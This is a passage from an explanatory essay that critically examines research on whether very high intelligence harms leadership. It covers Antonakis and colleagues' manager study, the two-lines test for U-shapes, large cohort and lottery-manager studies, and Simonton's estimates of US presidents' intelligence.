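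One result fits their second explanation poorly. Instrumental leadership, which is mostly about tasks, peaked at an IQ of 118, slightly below the 121 for transformational leadership. If an emphasis on tasks raises the best IQ, instrumental leadership might have been expected to peak higher. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the difference is small enough to be chance and Simonton's theory concerns what a group wants from its leader rather than which behaviours people rate.

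### How steep is the decline?

The claim that very intelligent managers get worse ratings depends on the slope above the peak, which the accepted manuscript reports inconsistently. Its text gives the average slope at a Wonderlic score of 35 as −.37 in one place and −.61 in another. The detailed table lists −.61 for a score of 35 and −.37 for a score of 32.5. The manuscript also equates a score of 35 with an IQ of 128, although the conversion formula gives 130. Fradera repeats 128 as the IQ above which the decline was clear.

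A slope of −.61 means that ratings fall by .61 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence at that point. The average slope is significant at the .05 level, but only three of the eight individual slopes are (charisma, knowing the organisation, and removing obstacles). Two more are significant at the .10 level.

The slopes in the table also do not match its peaks. The slope of a quadratic curve changes at a constant rate, so if it is .33 at the average score of 25.31, as in the table, and zero at the peak of 30.05, it should be about −.35 at a score of 35. The tabulated slopes instead cross zero at a score of about 28.7, which corresponds to an IQ of 117.

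The likely cause is a mix-up of units. Statistical software standardises the squared term separately, so its coefficient refers to standard deviations of the squared scores and has to be converted before it is used in the slope formula. When converted, the published coefficients reproduce all eight peaks to within about a tenth of a Wonderlic point. The tabulated slopes, however, match the unconverted coefficients. If this is what happened, the peak of 120 is still correct, but the decline above it is little more than half as steep as the table shows, and the average slope at an IQ of 130 would be only borderline significant.

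The correction helps the theory in one respect by making the curve flatter at 124, so the predicted peak fits the data better than the tabulated slopes imply.

On the corrected curve, the expected fall in ratings between an IQ of 120 and 130 is about 0.15 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.06 points on the 0-to-4 scale, too little for a manager to notice in a feedback report. The expected fall from 120 to 140 is about a quarter of a point.

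A quadratic curve is symmetrical, so the study's equation gives a manager with an IQ of 140 the same expected rating as one with an IQ of 100. Simonton's main model doesn't predict this symmetry, because influence in that model falls more slowly above the peak than below it.

### How few managers were above the peak

Antonakis and colleagues do not report how many managers scored above the peak of 30.05. If scores were normally distributed, with the sample's mean of 25.31 and standard deviation of 6.22, about 38 of the 171 managers (22%) would have scored above the peak and about 10 (6%) above 35.

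The published chart shows that the scores are close to normally distributed, with a slightly longer right tail. Allowing for that tail changes the estimates to about 36 and 12. Only two or three managers would have had IQs above 140, where the fitted drop becomes large enough to matter.

The evidence for the falling part of the curve comes from a few dozen managers, most of them just past the peak. Only about a dozen were in the range that popular accounts call super smart. In a quadratic model, the managers below the peak also influence the shape of the curve above it, which is one reason researchers want stricter tests than a significant squared term.

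The sample is also small for the number of controls. The researchers describe a model with 38 predictors, or one for every four or five managers. The 171 managers were spread across 25 countries, so some of the highest scorers may have had few colleagues in the same country for comparison.

### The predicted rise in bad leadership

Antonakis and colleagues also expected very intelligent managers to score higher on the three poorly regarded styles, but they found no significant effect of intelligence on any of them. The curve bent in the expected direction for laissez-faire leadership and waiting for problems, though by much less than its margin of error, and it bent the opposite way for watching for errors.

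Fradera interprets the results to mean that very clever managers struggled to use good habits rather than falling into bad ones. This may be true, but it assumes that the ratings describe what managers did. The null result also fits poorly with the idea that raters simply form a worse overall impression of very clever people. By Antonakis and House's account, a poor impression should lower the scores for good behaviour and raise the scores for bad behaviour. However, a sample of 171 could easily miss a modest rise in the scores for bad behaviour, so its absence is weak evidence.

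### Checks on the result

Antonakis and colleagues also analysed the data in several other ways. When they left out the controls for company, country and year, nine of the ten well-regarded scales still showed a significant curve, one of them only at the .10 level, so the controls did not create the curve. When they gave more weight to managers with more raters, the curve was significant for three of the five transformational scales and three of the four instrumental ones. When they analysed individual ratings instead of averages, it was significant for four of the five transformational scales and three of the four instrumental ones, although they could not correct for measurement error there.

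They also checked whether outliers alone had produced the curve, since one very clever and very unpopular manager could bend a curve fitted to so few high scorers. One method found no outliers. Another flagged a single manager, apparently the one with a score of 43, but removing this person made the bend stronger.

In another test, the researchers predicted each manager's ratings from a model fitted to the other 170. Leaving out intelligence increased the average error from .333 to .370, or by 11%. This suggests that intelligence helps predict the ratings of managers not used to fit the model. But the comparison removed both the straight-line and squared terms, so it does not isolate the squared term's contribution. It also covered only scales on which the squared term had already been found significant.

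Finally, they compared their model with one whose 38 predictors were random numbers. At this sample size, the random predictors would explain about 23% of the variance in ratings by chance, whereas the real model explained 55%. This suggests that the model's overall fit is not just chance, but personality, company and country account for most of that 55%.

These checks make it unlikely that one odd manager or one choice of controls produced the result. They all use the same 171 test scores, so they cannot replace a second sample.

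### The gap that nobody measured

Antonakis and colleagues gave intelligence tests to the managers but not to their subordinates, peers or bosses, so the gap between leader and group depends on an assumed group average of 106.

Contrary to a University of Lausanne press release, the results did not show that the best IQ for a leader depends directly on the team's average intelligence. To show this, the researchers would have needed groups with different averages and a peak that moved with those averages. Their controls for company and country let the curve's height vary but keep its peak at the same IQ. The 18-point gap that Antonakis recommends in the press release comes from the theory.

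Simonton's main model predicts a peak at 120 if the groups averaged about 102. His comprehension-only model, which puts the best leader half a standard deviation above the group, predicts the same peak if they averaged 112. Both averages are plausible for a mixture of office staff, managers and directors, so the results don't show which model is right.

### Taking the test in English

All the managers took the Wonderlic in English, but only 51 of the original 379 were in the United Kingdom, Ireland or the United States. Many of the others must have taken this timed test in a second language. Mashburn et al. (2024) classify the Wonderlic among tests that primarily measure acquired knowledge, which makes it more likely that language and schooling affected the scores.

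This matters most for the rising part of the curve. Some managers with low scores may have been intelligent but read English slowly. If they also spoke it less fluently at work, colleagues in a multinational company might have rated them lower for that reason. The controls for country would remove some of this effect, but fluency also varies within a country.

Weak English is a less convincing explanation for the decline in perceived effectiveness at the highest scores, because a manager has to read English well to answer 35 questions correctly in 12 minutes. It could still have shifted the peak, since a manager with an IQ of 120 on this test might score differently on a test in their first language.

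### Other reasons for a decline

The researchers did not ask raters whether they understood their manager. The closest item may be one that Antonakis and House kept for their strategy scale, on whether the leader "ensures that his/her vision is understood in specific terms". The curve for that scale bent downward, but no more strongly than the average for the eight scales.

The ratings contain no particular sign that a failure to communicate caused the decline. If it had, we might expect the decline to be steepest on the scales that depend most on communication, but inspiring people had the weakest bend of the eight. One of the strongest was for knowing the organisation and its environment, where a very intelligent manager should have an advantage. This is far from a refutation, because the differences between scales are probably within the margin of error, and a rater's general impression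 of a manager could influence the scores on several scales.

Promotion could also produce a decline. If companies quickly promote very intelligent managers who are good with people, but not equally intelligent ones who are bad with people, a study of middle managers would find that the most intelligent get lower ratings, even if intelligence never put anyone off. The controls for age and personality would reduce this problem but might not remove it, since a personality questionnaire doesn't measure everything that gets people promoted.

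### What the ratings do not measure

Some press coverage went well beyond the study, such as Inverse's *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists*. Most managers above the fitted curve's peak were only slightly past it, so even if the curve is exactly right, their expected ratings were close to the maximum. On that curve, a manager with an IQ of 130 would get about the same rating as one with an IQ of 111, the average in the study.

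The University of Lausanne's own account, *The leadership IQ dilemma*, is more careful and warns against assuming that greater intelligence necessarily reduces a leader's actual effectiveness. It adds that companies choosing senior executives partly by what subordinates and peers think of them may pass over very intelligent people who would do well in a more strategic job.

Antonakis and colleagues call for larger and more diverse samples before anyone draws definite conclusions about the curve or where it peaks. They also warn against reading their results as evidence that high intelligence does not matter for leadership. They write that very intelligent leaders might not be seen as effective even though they may be objectively effective.

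## Whether the downturn survives stricter tests and larger samples

The evidence for a downturn among managers is a negative squared term in a regression, the only coefficient that Antonakis and colleagues required to be significant. That term could also be significant if ratings rose with intelligence and then leveled off without falling.

### How a plateau can look like a peak

Suppose that average ratings rise by half a point for every ten points of IQ up to 100 and then stay at 3.6, and that a study has equal numbers of managers at seven IQ levels. The table compares these invented averages with the best-fitting quadratic curve.

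| IQ | Actual average rating | Rating on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| 90 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 3.60 | 3.42 |
| 110 | 3.60 | 3.62 |
| 120 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| 130 | 3.60 | 3.67 |
| 140 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

If x is the IQ minus 110, divided by ten, the fitted curve is

rating = 3.62 + 0.143x − 0.060x².

The fitted quadratic peaks at x = 1.2, an IQ of 122, and falls by 0.19 points between there and 140, although the actual ratings never fall. A quadratic bends by the same amount everywhere, so one that bends enough to follow the levelling-off near 100 has to turn down at higher IQs. Even if every ten points of IQ added a further 0.02 to the actual ratings, so that they rose all the way, the fitted curve would peak at 124.

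A larger sample would not solve the problem. With 24 managers at each level, and individual ratings that vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.4, the squared term would typically be more than six standard errors from zero, and adding managers would only make it more significant. Testing the slope at a high IQ, as Antonakis and colleagues did, does not help either, because that slope comes from the same fitted curve. In the example, the slope at an IQ of 140 would typically be nearly four standard errors below zero.

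The managers' real scores cluster around the average, which changes the numbers somewhat. Suppose that ratings rose in a straight line up to an IQ of about 102 and were level above it. A quadratic fitted to normally distributed scores with the study's mean and standard deviation would then peak at about 120, where Antonakis and colleagues found the peak. Only the lowest-scoring quarter or so of managers would get lower ratings than the rest, and some of them may just have been slow readers of English. This doesn't show that ratings levelled off at 102, but the squared term can't rule it out.

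### Two lines instead of one curve

Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write about research methods on the blog Data Colada, proposed a more direct test that checks for the rise and the fall separately. The first version, in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014), splits the data at the peak of the fitted quadratic and fits a straight line to each part.

Researchers who had claimed that sports teams can have too much talent reran their own data with the two-lines test. In basketball, the second line sloped down significantly (p = .026), as they had predicted. In soccer, it did not (p = .53), although a quadratic regression had shown a significant inverted U in both sports.

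Simonsohn published an improved version as *Two Lines* (2018). To test for an inverted U, it works as follows:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its highest point, ignoring the two ends of the range.
2. Starting from that point, choose a break point that gives more data to whichever line has the weaker evidence. Simonsohn calls this the Robin Hood procedure, because it takes from the stronger line to help the weaker one.
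3. Fit one straight line below the break and another above it, without forcing them to meet.
4. Accept an inverted U only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are significant.

Simonsohn's current software, *twolines*, follows the same steps. In the invented example, a line fitted to the ratings from 120 to 140 would be flat, so the test would correctly find no evidence of a downturn.

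Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, compared the methods on simulated data. Under some realistic conditions, quadratic regression produced a false U-shape 100% of the time. One example is when the true relation is logarithmic, so it flattens but never turns down. Quadratic regression could also miss a real U-shape, even in an infinitely large sample.

Simonsohn argues that each straight line only has to estimate the average slope in its part of the range, which it can do even if the true relation is curved there. The test can therefore be useful even though two lines with a gap between them are also the wrong model of how ratings behave. He doesn't make the lines meet because the data on one side would then affect the slope on the other. He recommends flexible curves for displaying the data, but not for the test, because whether they show a U-shape may depend on the choice of smoothing.

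Yair Heller found a more serious problem with the test, which gave a false positive about 20% of the time when the data were noisier in a flat part of the relation than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which do not assume equal noise throughout. Quent (2021), in *Finding a U-shape with Bayesian interrupted regression*, proposed a Bayesian variant for researchers who do not want to rely on significance tests.

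An older alternative comes from Lind and Mehlum (2010), who agreed in *With or Without U?* that the usual test of the squared term is flawed and derived a stricter one. Simonsohn objects that their test, when applied to a quadratic, is valid only if the true relation is quadratic. Simonton's main model is lopsided rather than quadratic, so the objection applies here even if his theory is right.

Passing the two-lines test shows that a curve changes direction, but not that it is steep. Nelson and Simonsohn also applied the first version of their test to a much-cited study of competition and innovation, and the second line was clearly negative (z = −3.75). *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) appears to use the same data without trimming the top and bottom 10% of observations, and its quadratic curves are much flatter than those in the original paper.

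### The test and the managers

Antonakis and colleagues did not include a two-lines test among their robustness checks. They changed the controls, the weights and the treatment of outliers, but kept the squared term throughout, so these checks don't test for a plateau.

Running the test on the same data might miss a real downturn. If the fitted curve is exactly right and the break falls near its peak, the second line would depend on about 38 managers and, by a rough calculation, would have about a one in three chance of being significantly negative. Failing the test would therefore be only weak evidence against the theory, although passing it would be good evidence for it.

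A replication would need intelligence scores for roughly 500 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. It would need more if the true decline is shallower than the fitted one, which is likely because small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Ideally, the replication would also test the raters' intelligence.

### Larger studies of other outcomes

Much larger studies have looked for a bend in the relation between intelligence and other kinds of success. Personnel researchers usually hold that job performance rises with ability in a straight line. Antonakis and colleagues cite Coward and Sackett's 1990 paper, subtitled "A reconfirmation", for this view. If it is right, high intelligence is less likely to be a general disadvantage, but what supervisors or customers want from a worker differs from what subordinates want in a leader.

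Antonakis and colleagues also cite a large 2013 study in which Ganzach and three co-authors found a nonlinear effect of intelligence on pay and suggested that earlier studies had missed such effects because their samples were too small. This is a reasonable defence of the inverted U against a long record of straight-line results, particularly since a bend is even harder to detect than a slope when the range of intelligence is narrow. But a nonlinear effect can also level off or grow steeper, so the pay study is not in itself evidence that intelligence ever does harm.

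*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the most direct challenge to the general idea that a person can be too intelligent. It used four studies that followed representative groups in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1957 onwards, 48,558 people in all. Each study had measured ability in youth, and the paper compared linear and nonlinear effects of ability on occupational, educational, health and social outcomes later in life.

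Brown and colleagues found that most effects were either a moderate to strong upward trend or practically zero. Adding nonlinear terms raised explained variance by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and nearly all the nonlinear effects were either too small to matter or did not appear consistently across the four groups and survey years. They found no disadvantage to higher ability and no threshold above which more of it stopped helping.

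These samples are far better suited to detecting a downturn than the manager study. If scores were normally distributed, about 4,400 of the 48,558 people would have had IQs above 120 and about 1,100 above 130, though not everyone would have data on every outcome. The nonlinear effects are much smaller than the one among managers, where the squared term explained a further 3.4 percentage points of the variance. A study would need nearly 8,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a term that explains a further 0.1 points, so the manager study was too small to reliably detect such an effect.

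Brown and colleagues contradict the popular claim that an IQ above 120 is useless or harmful in life generally, but they don't directly contradict a claim about how colleagues rate their managers. Their abstract does not mention leadership, and the outcomes it lists are not ratings by followers. Someone could get slightly worse ratings from subordinates and still have a better job, a higher income and better health than less intelligent people.

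The cohort results are some indirect evidence against the downturn, because if colleagues' opinions affect careers, a large penalty for very intelligent managers should reduce their occupational success. But most people in the four studies were presumably not managers, and the penalty in the manager study is small until IQ is well above 130. The cohort results are therefore strong evidence against a severe downturn that affects careers, but only weak evidence against a mild one that appears in questionnaires.

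### How promotion can create a false peak

Brown and colleagues also measured ability before anyone was promoted. A study of existing managers includes only people companies chose, which can make intelligence look harmful when it isn't.

Suppose that every manager starts with a rating of 1 and gains 0, 1 or 2 points for low, medium or high people skills, and that the three levels are equally common at every IQ. An IQ of 120 or 140 adds one point and an IQ of 100 adds none, so the true pattern is a plateau. The company gives candidates 0, 1 or 2 points for IQs of 100, 120 and 140, adds their points for people skills, and promotes anyone with a total of at least 2.

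| IQ | Average rating if everyone were a manager | People skills of those promoted | Average rating of those promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 120 | 3.0 | 1 or 2 | 3.5 |
| 140 | 3.0 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3.0 |

Among the people promoted, ratings peak at an IQ of 120 and then fall by half a point. Managers with an IQ of 100 were promoted only if they were excellent with people, while some with an IQ of 140 were promoted despite having no people skills. A two-lines test would not help, because ratings really do fall among these managers, but it would be a mistake to conclude that their intelligence caused the fall.

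In this example, the false peak appears only with both the plateau and the promotion rule. If intelligence instead added half a point at each step, the promoted managers would average 3.0 at every IQ, and there would be no relation to find. By contrast, promotion out of middle management can create a downturn at the highest IQs even when the underlying relation is a rising straight line, because the best all-rounders leave for senior jobs.

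Such selection is possible even though none of the companies reported using intelligence tests, because a company can favour intelligent people by promoting those who do good work.

The manager data contain some signs of such a trade-off. Managers with higher intelligence scores tended to be less extraverted (a correlation of −.18) and less conscientious (−.15), as we would expect if companies accepted strength in one trait to make up for weakness in another. The analysis controlled for both traits, but not for similar ones that the questionnaire did not measure. However, agreeableness strongly predicted ratings and was almost unrelated to intelligence (.04), so the trade-off does not extend to every trait that colleagues like.

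### Managers chosen by lottery

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who manages whom. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that did this with 555 people at the University of Essex, most of them graduate students. The experiment measured what teams achieved rather than what anyone thought of the manager.

Each of 186 managers led four different teams of two workers, for about 15 minutes per team. The teams solved sets of numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's overall score was its lowest score on the three sets. The manager decided who worked on which set and could reassign workers at any time. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, but it did not show which set was lagging, so the manager had to ask the workers.

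All the participants had already solved similar problems alone. Weidmann and colleagues used those results to predict each team's score, then averaged the difference between actual and predicted scores over each manager's four teams. Clever managers therefore got no credit just for solving more problems themselves, only for making the team do better than its members' individual abilities predicted.

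Managers who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, made their teams perform better. The correlation was .22 among the 90 managers chosen by lottery (p = .04) and .29 among the 96 chosen because they most wanted the job. Older research on leadership in general found similar correlations, but here the outcome was objective and nobody could choose their own team.

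The published correlations and regressions fit a straight line to the effect of fluid intelligence, so they can't rule out a downturn at the top. Weidmann and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing managers. Choosing the third of participants who were best at economic decision-making (allocating limited resources) gave managers 0.7 standard deviations better than letting people volunteer. Choosing the third with the highest fluid intelligence gave a result that was not significantly different from choosing on decision-making. If performance collapsed a little above average intelligence, choosing the most intelligent third should have produced poor managers. But that third starts less than half a standard deviation above the average, and the comparison involves only about 30 managers, so it provides little evidence about the very top.

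The experiment was also an easy test for very intelligent managers. They had to give short instructions about puzzles, not persuade people to accept a complicated strategy. Because the participants were students, the gap in intelligence was probably modest. If poor comprehension takes months to damage a working relationship, the damage would not show up in 15 minutes.

Letting people volunteer also changed which traits seemed to matter. Among managers who had wanted the job most, those who rated themselves as more extraverted or politically skilled did worse (correlations of −.23 and −.24). Among lottery managers, these correlations were close to zero. A researcher who studied only the volunteers might have concluded that extraversion makes people bad managers, even though the result depended on how the managers were selected.

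Outside the laboratory, the results for intelligence are mixed. Among 73 of the managers whose careers the researchers could follow on LinkedIn, each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence was associated with 0.13 more promotions per year. In a South American grocery chain, however, fluid intelligence did not predict how much a store manager raised sales (estimate −0.03, standard error 0.09, 94 managers), while economic decision-making did (estimate 0.19). The summary of the 2024 version of the study, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, lists both abilities as predictors of managers' performance, but the abstract of the 2026 version, in press at *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, lists only economic decision-making.

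The company chose the store managers and decided where they worked, rather than selecting and assigning them at random. The missing relation could therefore result from promotion, as in the example above. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A symmetrical peak would also produce a correlation near zero, and the published sales regressions do not test for a peak.

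## What estimates of presidents' intelligence show

Gibb was thinking of crowds and governments when he wrote that people prefer leaders they can understand, and US presidents are closer to what he had in mind than store managers are. They have millions of followers, and both voters and historians have judged them. Simonton has studied them since the 1980s. His main result is that historians rate presidents higher the more intellectually brilliant they were, in a straight line with no peak, which goes against what his own theory suggests. But he also found that brighter presidents were less likely to win election by a landslide.

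Most presidents died before intelligence tests existed, so both results depend on historiometry, the statistical study of historical figures through biographies and other records. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, combined three measures of intellect to score all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush.

### Three measures of intellect

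In 1926, the American psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 historical geniuses. She compiled a chronology of what each person had achieved in childhood and youth, and several raters compared the age at each accomplishment with the age at which most people would manage it. Like Hollingworth's, Cox's IQs were ratios of mental age to actual age, so they measure how early someone developed. She estimated each person's IQ for two periods, up to about age 17 and from then to 26, both with and without a correction for gaps in the biographical record, making four IQs per person.

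Only eight of the geniuses Cox studied had been president, and their IQs depend heavily on which of her four scores we use. They average 128 on the uncorrected childhood scores and 152 on the corrected scores for early adulthood. The correction alone raises John Adams's childhood IQ from 120 to 150. Simonton acknowledges that the corrected scores may be too high.

Simonton (1986), in *Presidential personality*, used a different method to score the 39 presidents from Washington to Ronald Reagan. Researchers copied descriptions of each president's personality from biographical sources and removed anything that identified him. Other people then marked which of 300 adjectives fitted each anonymous description. They agreed well enough on 110 adjectives, which Simonton reduced to 14 dimensions by factor analysis, a method that finds groups of adjectives that tend to go together. He named one dimension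 Intellectual Brilliance.

*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) lists how strongly each adjective is associated with the Brilliance dimension, from −1 to 1. The highest are wide interests (.85), artistic (.84), inventive (.76) and curious (.74). Intelligent is in the middle (.64), and dull lowers a president's score (−.71). A shrewd president with no interest in art or ideas could therefore have a high IQ and a low Brilliance score. Scores are in standard deviations from the average president, so zero means average among presidents, not among citizens.

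The third measure is openness to experience, a personality trait that covers imagination, curiosity and receptiveness to art and new ideas. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked experts on each president, mainly biographers, to fill in a standard personality questionnaire about him. The answers gave openness scores for 32 presidents on a scale from 0 to 100.

The three measures agree fairly well. Brilliance correlates .69 with Openness and .70 to .82 with Cox's IQs. Openness correlates .74 to .92 with the IQs. Simonton concludes that all three reflect the same underlying intellectual power. But the correlations with IQ come from only eight men, and Openness is much less closely related to intelligence in the general population.

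### How the algorithm fills the gaps

With Brilliance, Openness and four IQs for each of 42 presidents, a complete table has 252 scores. The sources supplied 103 of them. Simonton estimated the other 149 with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Put a first guess in every gap, such as the average for that measure.
2. Calculate the averages, spreads and correlations of all six measures from the filled table.
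3. Use these to predict each missing score from the scores that the president does have.
4. Recalculate the averages, spreads and correlations, allowing for the uncertainty in the predictions, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of gap-filling imputation, and it adds no information beyond what was already available. For the 34 presidents whom Cox did not study, the IQ is predicted from Brilliance and Openness, so it is not separate evidence of how clever they were.

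The table gives some of the results. Each IQ range runs from the lowest of the four estimates to the highest.

| President | Brilliance | Openness | IQ estimates | Source of the IQs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 3.1 | 99.1 | 145–160 | Cox |
| John Quincy Adams | 1.2 | 98.0 | 165–175 | Cox |
| Abraham Lincoln | 0.8 | 95.0 | 125–150 | Cox |
| George Washington | 0.3 | 14.0 | 125–140 | Cox |
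| Ulysses S. Grant | −1.4 | 2.3 | 110–130 | Cox |
| John F. Kennedy | 1.8 | 82.0 | 139–160 | Imputed |
| Jimmy Carter | 0.0 | 77.0 | 130–157 | Imputed |
| William Howard Taft | 0.0 | 1.0 | 115–140 | Imputed |
| Ronald Reagan | 0.4 | 10.0 | 118–142 | Imputed |
| Warren Harding | −2.0 | 10.0 | 108–140 | Imputed |
| George W. Bush | −0.7 (imputed) | 0.0 | 111–139 | Imputed |

Carter and Taft have the same Brilliance score, but Carter's lowest IQ estimate is nearly 16 points higher because biographers rated him much more open. Reagan and Harding have the same Openness score, and Reagan is only about 10 points ahead despite a far higher Brilliance score. The imputed IQs therefore depend more on Openness than on Brilliance.

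The scores were not missing completely at random, although a statistical test did not reject that assumption (p = .284). Cox included only people famous enough for her list of geniuses, and the presidents without Openness scores were those too obscure to have enough biographers. The eight men who link IQ to the other two measures are therefore an unusual group even among presidents, and they were selected partly for fame, which is close to what the scores are supposed to predict.

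### The IQ of George W. Bush

Bush had only one original score, an Openness of 0.0, which was the lowest of any president. From this alone, the algorithm produced his Brilliance score of −0.7 and his four IQs. His father and Bill Clinton also had nothing but an Openness score, and the published figures for all three men fit this line almost exactly:

uncorrected childhood IQ = 111.1 + 0.30 × Openness.

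Openness cannot be lower than zero, so the algorithm could not have given Bush an IQ below 111. Simonton infers from the estimates that Bush is "definitely intelligent". That is probably true, and Bush's reported SAT score and Harvard MBA support it, but the estimates would have implied the same about anyone in his position. An internet hoax gave Bush an IQ of 91, and the algorithm could not have produced that figure even if it had been accurate.

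The Openness score was also unusually uncertain. None of the few available biographers returned the questionnaire in time, so Rubenzer and Faschingbauer read biographies of Bush and rated him themselves. Three raters eventually responded, but the two researchers still advised more caution with Bush than with other presidents. If his Openness had been 30 instead of 0, the same line would give an estimated IQ of 120.

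Simonton then predicted Bush's standing with historians. He multiplied the imputed Brilliance score of −0.7 by .56, the correlation between Brilliance and rated greatness, and got −0.39, or about two fifths of a standard deviation below the average president. That would place Bush 26th of 42, about level with Carter. Simonton calls the conclusion tentative and notes that many other things affect a president's reputation.

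### Brilliance and greatness

Simonton measured greatness by averaging a dozen surveys and ratings by historians and other experts, the earliest from 1948. The ratings agree so closely that their average has a reliability of .99. The experts therefore share an opinion of the presidents, though that opinion could still be wrong. Greatness in this sense is effectiveness as perceived by scholars looking back, rather than by followers.

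| Measure | Presidents with original scores | Correlation with greatness |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliance | 39 | .56 |
| Openness | 32 | .34 |
| Cox's IQs (four versions) | 8 | .31 to .35 |

On these figures, Brilliance accounts for about 31% of the differences in greatness and Openness for about 12%. With so few presidents, the correlation for Brilliance could plausibly be anywhere from .30 to .74. Good Authority's *Even if Trump is as smart as he says he is* describes a link between IQ and greatness that is not necessarily large. Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?* makes the stronger claim that, roughly speaking, the smarter the president, the better.

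Only three of the 42 Brilliance scores are imputed, so imputation can't explain the .56 correlation with greatness. Simonton reports that the original 39 scores also correlated .56 with the results of a single survey of 846 experts. None of the other 13 personality dimensions, which include achievement drive and Machiavellianism, was related to greatness. A correlation this strong is very unlikely to arise by chance, even when 14 dimensions are tested.

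Simonton then argues that IQ is too narrow to predict a president's performance and that debates about presidents' IQs are therefore misplaced. His data do not really support this. For most presidents, the IQ score is a mixture of Openness and Brilliance in which Openness counts for more, so its correlation with greatness is naturally close to the .34 for Openness. Only the eight presidents in Cox's book have IQ estimates based on independent evidence, which is far too few to show whether IQ or Brilliance predicts greatness better.

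Two of those eight, John Quincy Adams and Jefferson, illustrate his point. Adams has the highest IQ estimates of any president, but Jefferson's Brilliance score is nearly two standard deviations higher than Adams's. Experts usually rank Jefferson in the top four and Adams only slightly above average. *Smart and Smarter*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also noted that voters turned Adams out after one term. Adams may have been the more precocious child and Jefferson the more creative adult. Or Jefferson may be known for his wide interests partly because he became a famous president, which would raise his Brilliance score along with his greatness rating.

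### Kings and queens

Simonton's earlier study of 342 European hereditary monarchs found an even stronger relation. Their rated intelligence correlated .67 with rated leadership, .32 with eminence, .23 with morality and .13 with the number of notable events in their reigns. The .67 correlation may be high partly because monarchs inherit their position, so there should be less range restriction among them than among presidents.

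But the raters knew which monarch they were rating. Someone who has read that a king won his wars and reformed his treasury will probably rate him as both clever and a good leader. The intelligence ratings also correlated closely with the description "able" in biographical entries, which is nearly a judgment of leadership. The correlation of .67 is therefore weaker evidence than the smaller one for presidents, whose raters worked from anonymous extracts.

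Simonton attributed about two thirds of the variation in monarchs' fame to the number of significant events during their reigns. Events that a monarch could hardly control counted about as much as those within the monarch's power, and good events counted about as much as bad ones.

### No inverted U

Simonton states in a footnote that presidential greatness is a positive linear function of Brilliance, not the inverted-U function his 1985 theory had suggested. He credits this result to the 1986 study.

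The findings about presidents do not refute the theory, however. Simonton's models predict how much influence a person has over the group they lead, and historians are not part of that group. Historians did not have to decide whether to follow Jefferson, and they have had two centuries to understand what he meant. They are also better educated than most citizens, so even if they admired only presidents they could understand, their ideal president would be more intelligent than the voters' ideal, as in Model 4.

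There are also too few presidents to detect a curve. If the squared term explained a further 3.4 percentage points of the differences in greatness, as it did in the managers' ratings, it would have only about a one in four chance of being significant in a simple regression of greatness on Brilliance for 39 presidents. An 80% chance would require about 150 presidents.

The outcome would also depend heavily on Thomas Jefferson. Only four of the 39 presidents have original Brilliance scores more than one standard deviation above the average: Jefferson, Kennedy, Woodrow Wilson and John Quincy Adams. Jefferson's score is so extreme that it accounts for about 69% of the variation in the squared scores. A test for a downturn in this sample would therefore mostly check whether historians rate him lower than a straight line predicts. They rate him very highly, which counts against a severe downturn,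 but an equally brilliant president with a worse reputation could have changed the result.

### Landslides

In the same footnote, Simonton adds that exceptional intellect can still be a liability, because highly intelligent presidents are much less likely to win by a landslide. He cites his 1987 book *Why Presidents Succeed*, which followed the 1986 study that produced the Brilliance scores. *Presidential Personality and Performance*, a set of his lecture slides, reports that Brilliance is positively related to greatness and negatively related to electoral success. Neither the footnote nor the slides give the size of the negative relation. The Kirkus review of *Why Presidents Succeed* describes the research as inductive, so the finding may have come from a broad search for patterns rather than from a test of a prediction.

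We can roughly estimate the size of the relation from the published Brilliance scores and official election results. Between 1824 and 1980, 29 presidents with original scores won at least one election with a national popular vote. The correlation between their Brilliance and their share of the popular vote in their first win is −.38. Each additional standard deviation of Brilliance is associated with a vote share about 2.7 percentage points lower. The correlation with the winner's lead over the runner-up is weaker, at −.28, and is not statistically significant.

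Some individual elections fit the pattern very well. Harding, the least brilliant president, won 60% of the vote in 1920. Kennedy, the most brilliant president of the twentieth century, won in 1960 by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

But much of the relation comes from three elections in which several strong candidates split the vote. John Quincy Adams got 31% in 1824, Lincoln 40% in 1860 and Wilson 42% in 1912, and all three have high Brilliance scores. Without them, the correlation with vote share falls to −.10. Lincoln and Wilson also beat their nearest rivals by at least ten points, so their low shares hardly suggest that voters found them too clever. Simonton may have defined a landslide differently and found a stronger relation, but any definition would rely on the same few dozen elections.

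### Why historians and voters can disagree

If the landslide finding is real, it is compatible with the straight-line relation, because voters choose between candidates before they know how the next four years will go, while historians judge a presidency knowing how it turned out. A brilliant candidate could lose votes by seeming remote or complicated and still govern well enough to earn a good reputation later. Gibb believed something close to this.

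Simonton's theory offers one explanation. If voters average an IQ of 100, his main model puts the best leader's IQ at 119, and even the lowest estimates place nearly half of the presidents above that. More intelligence could then lose them votes. But Brilliance also includes artistic taste and idealism, which some voters might dislike even in a candidate they understand.

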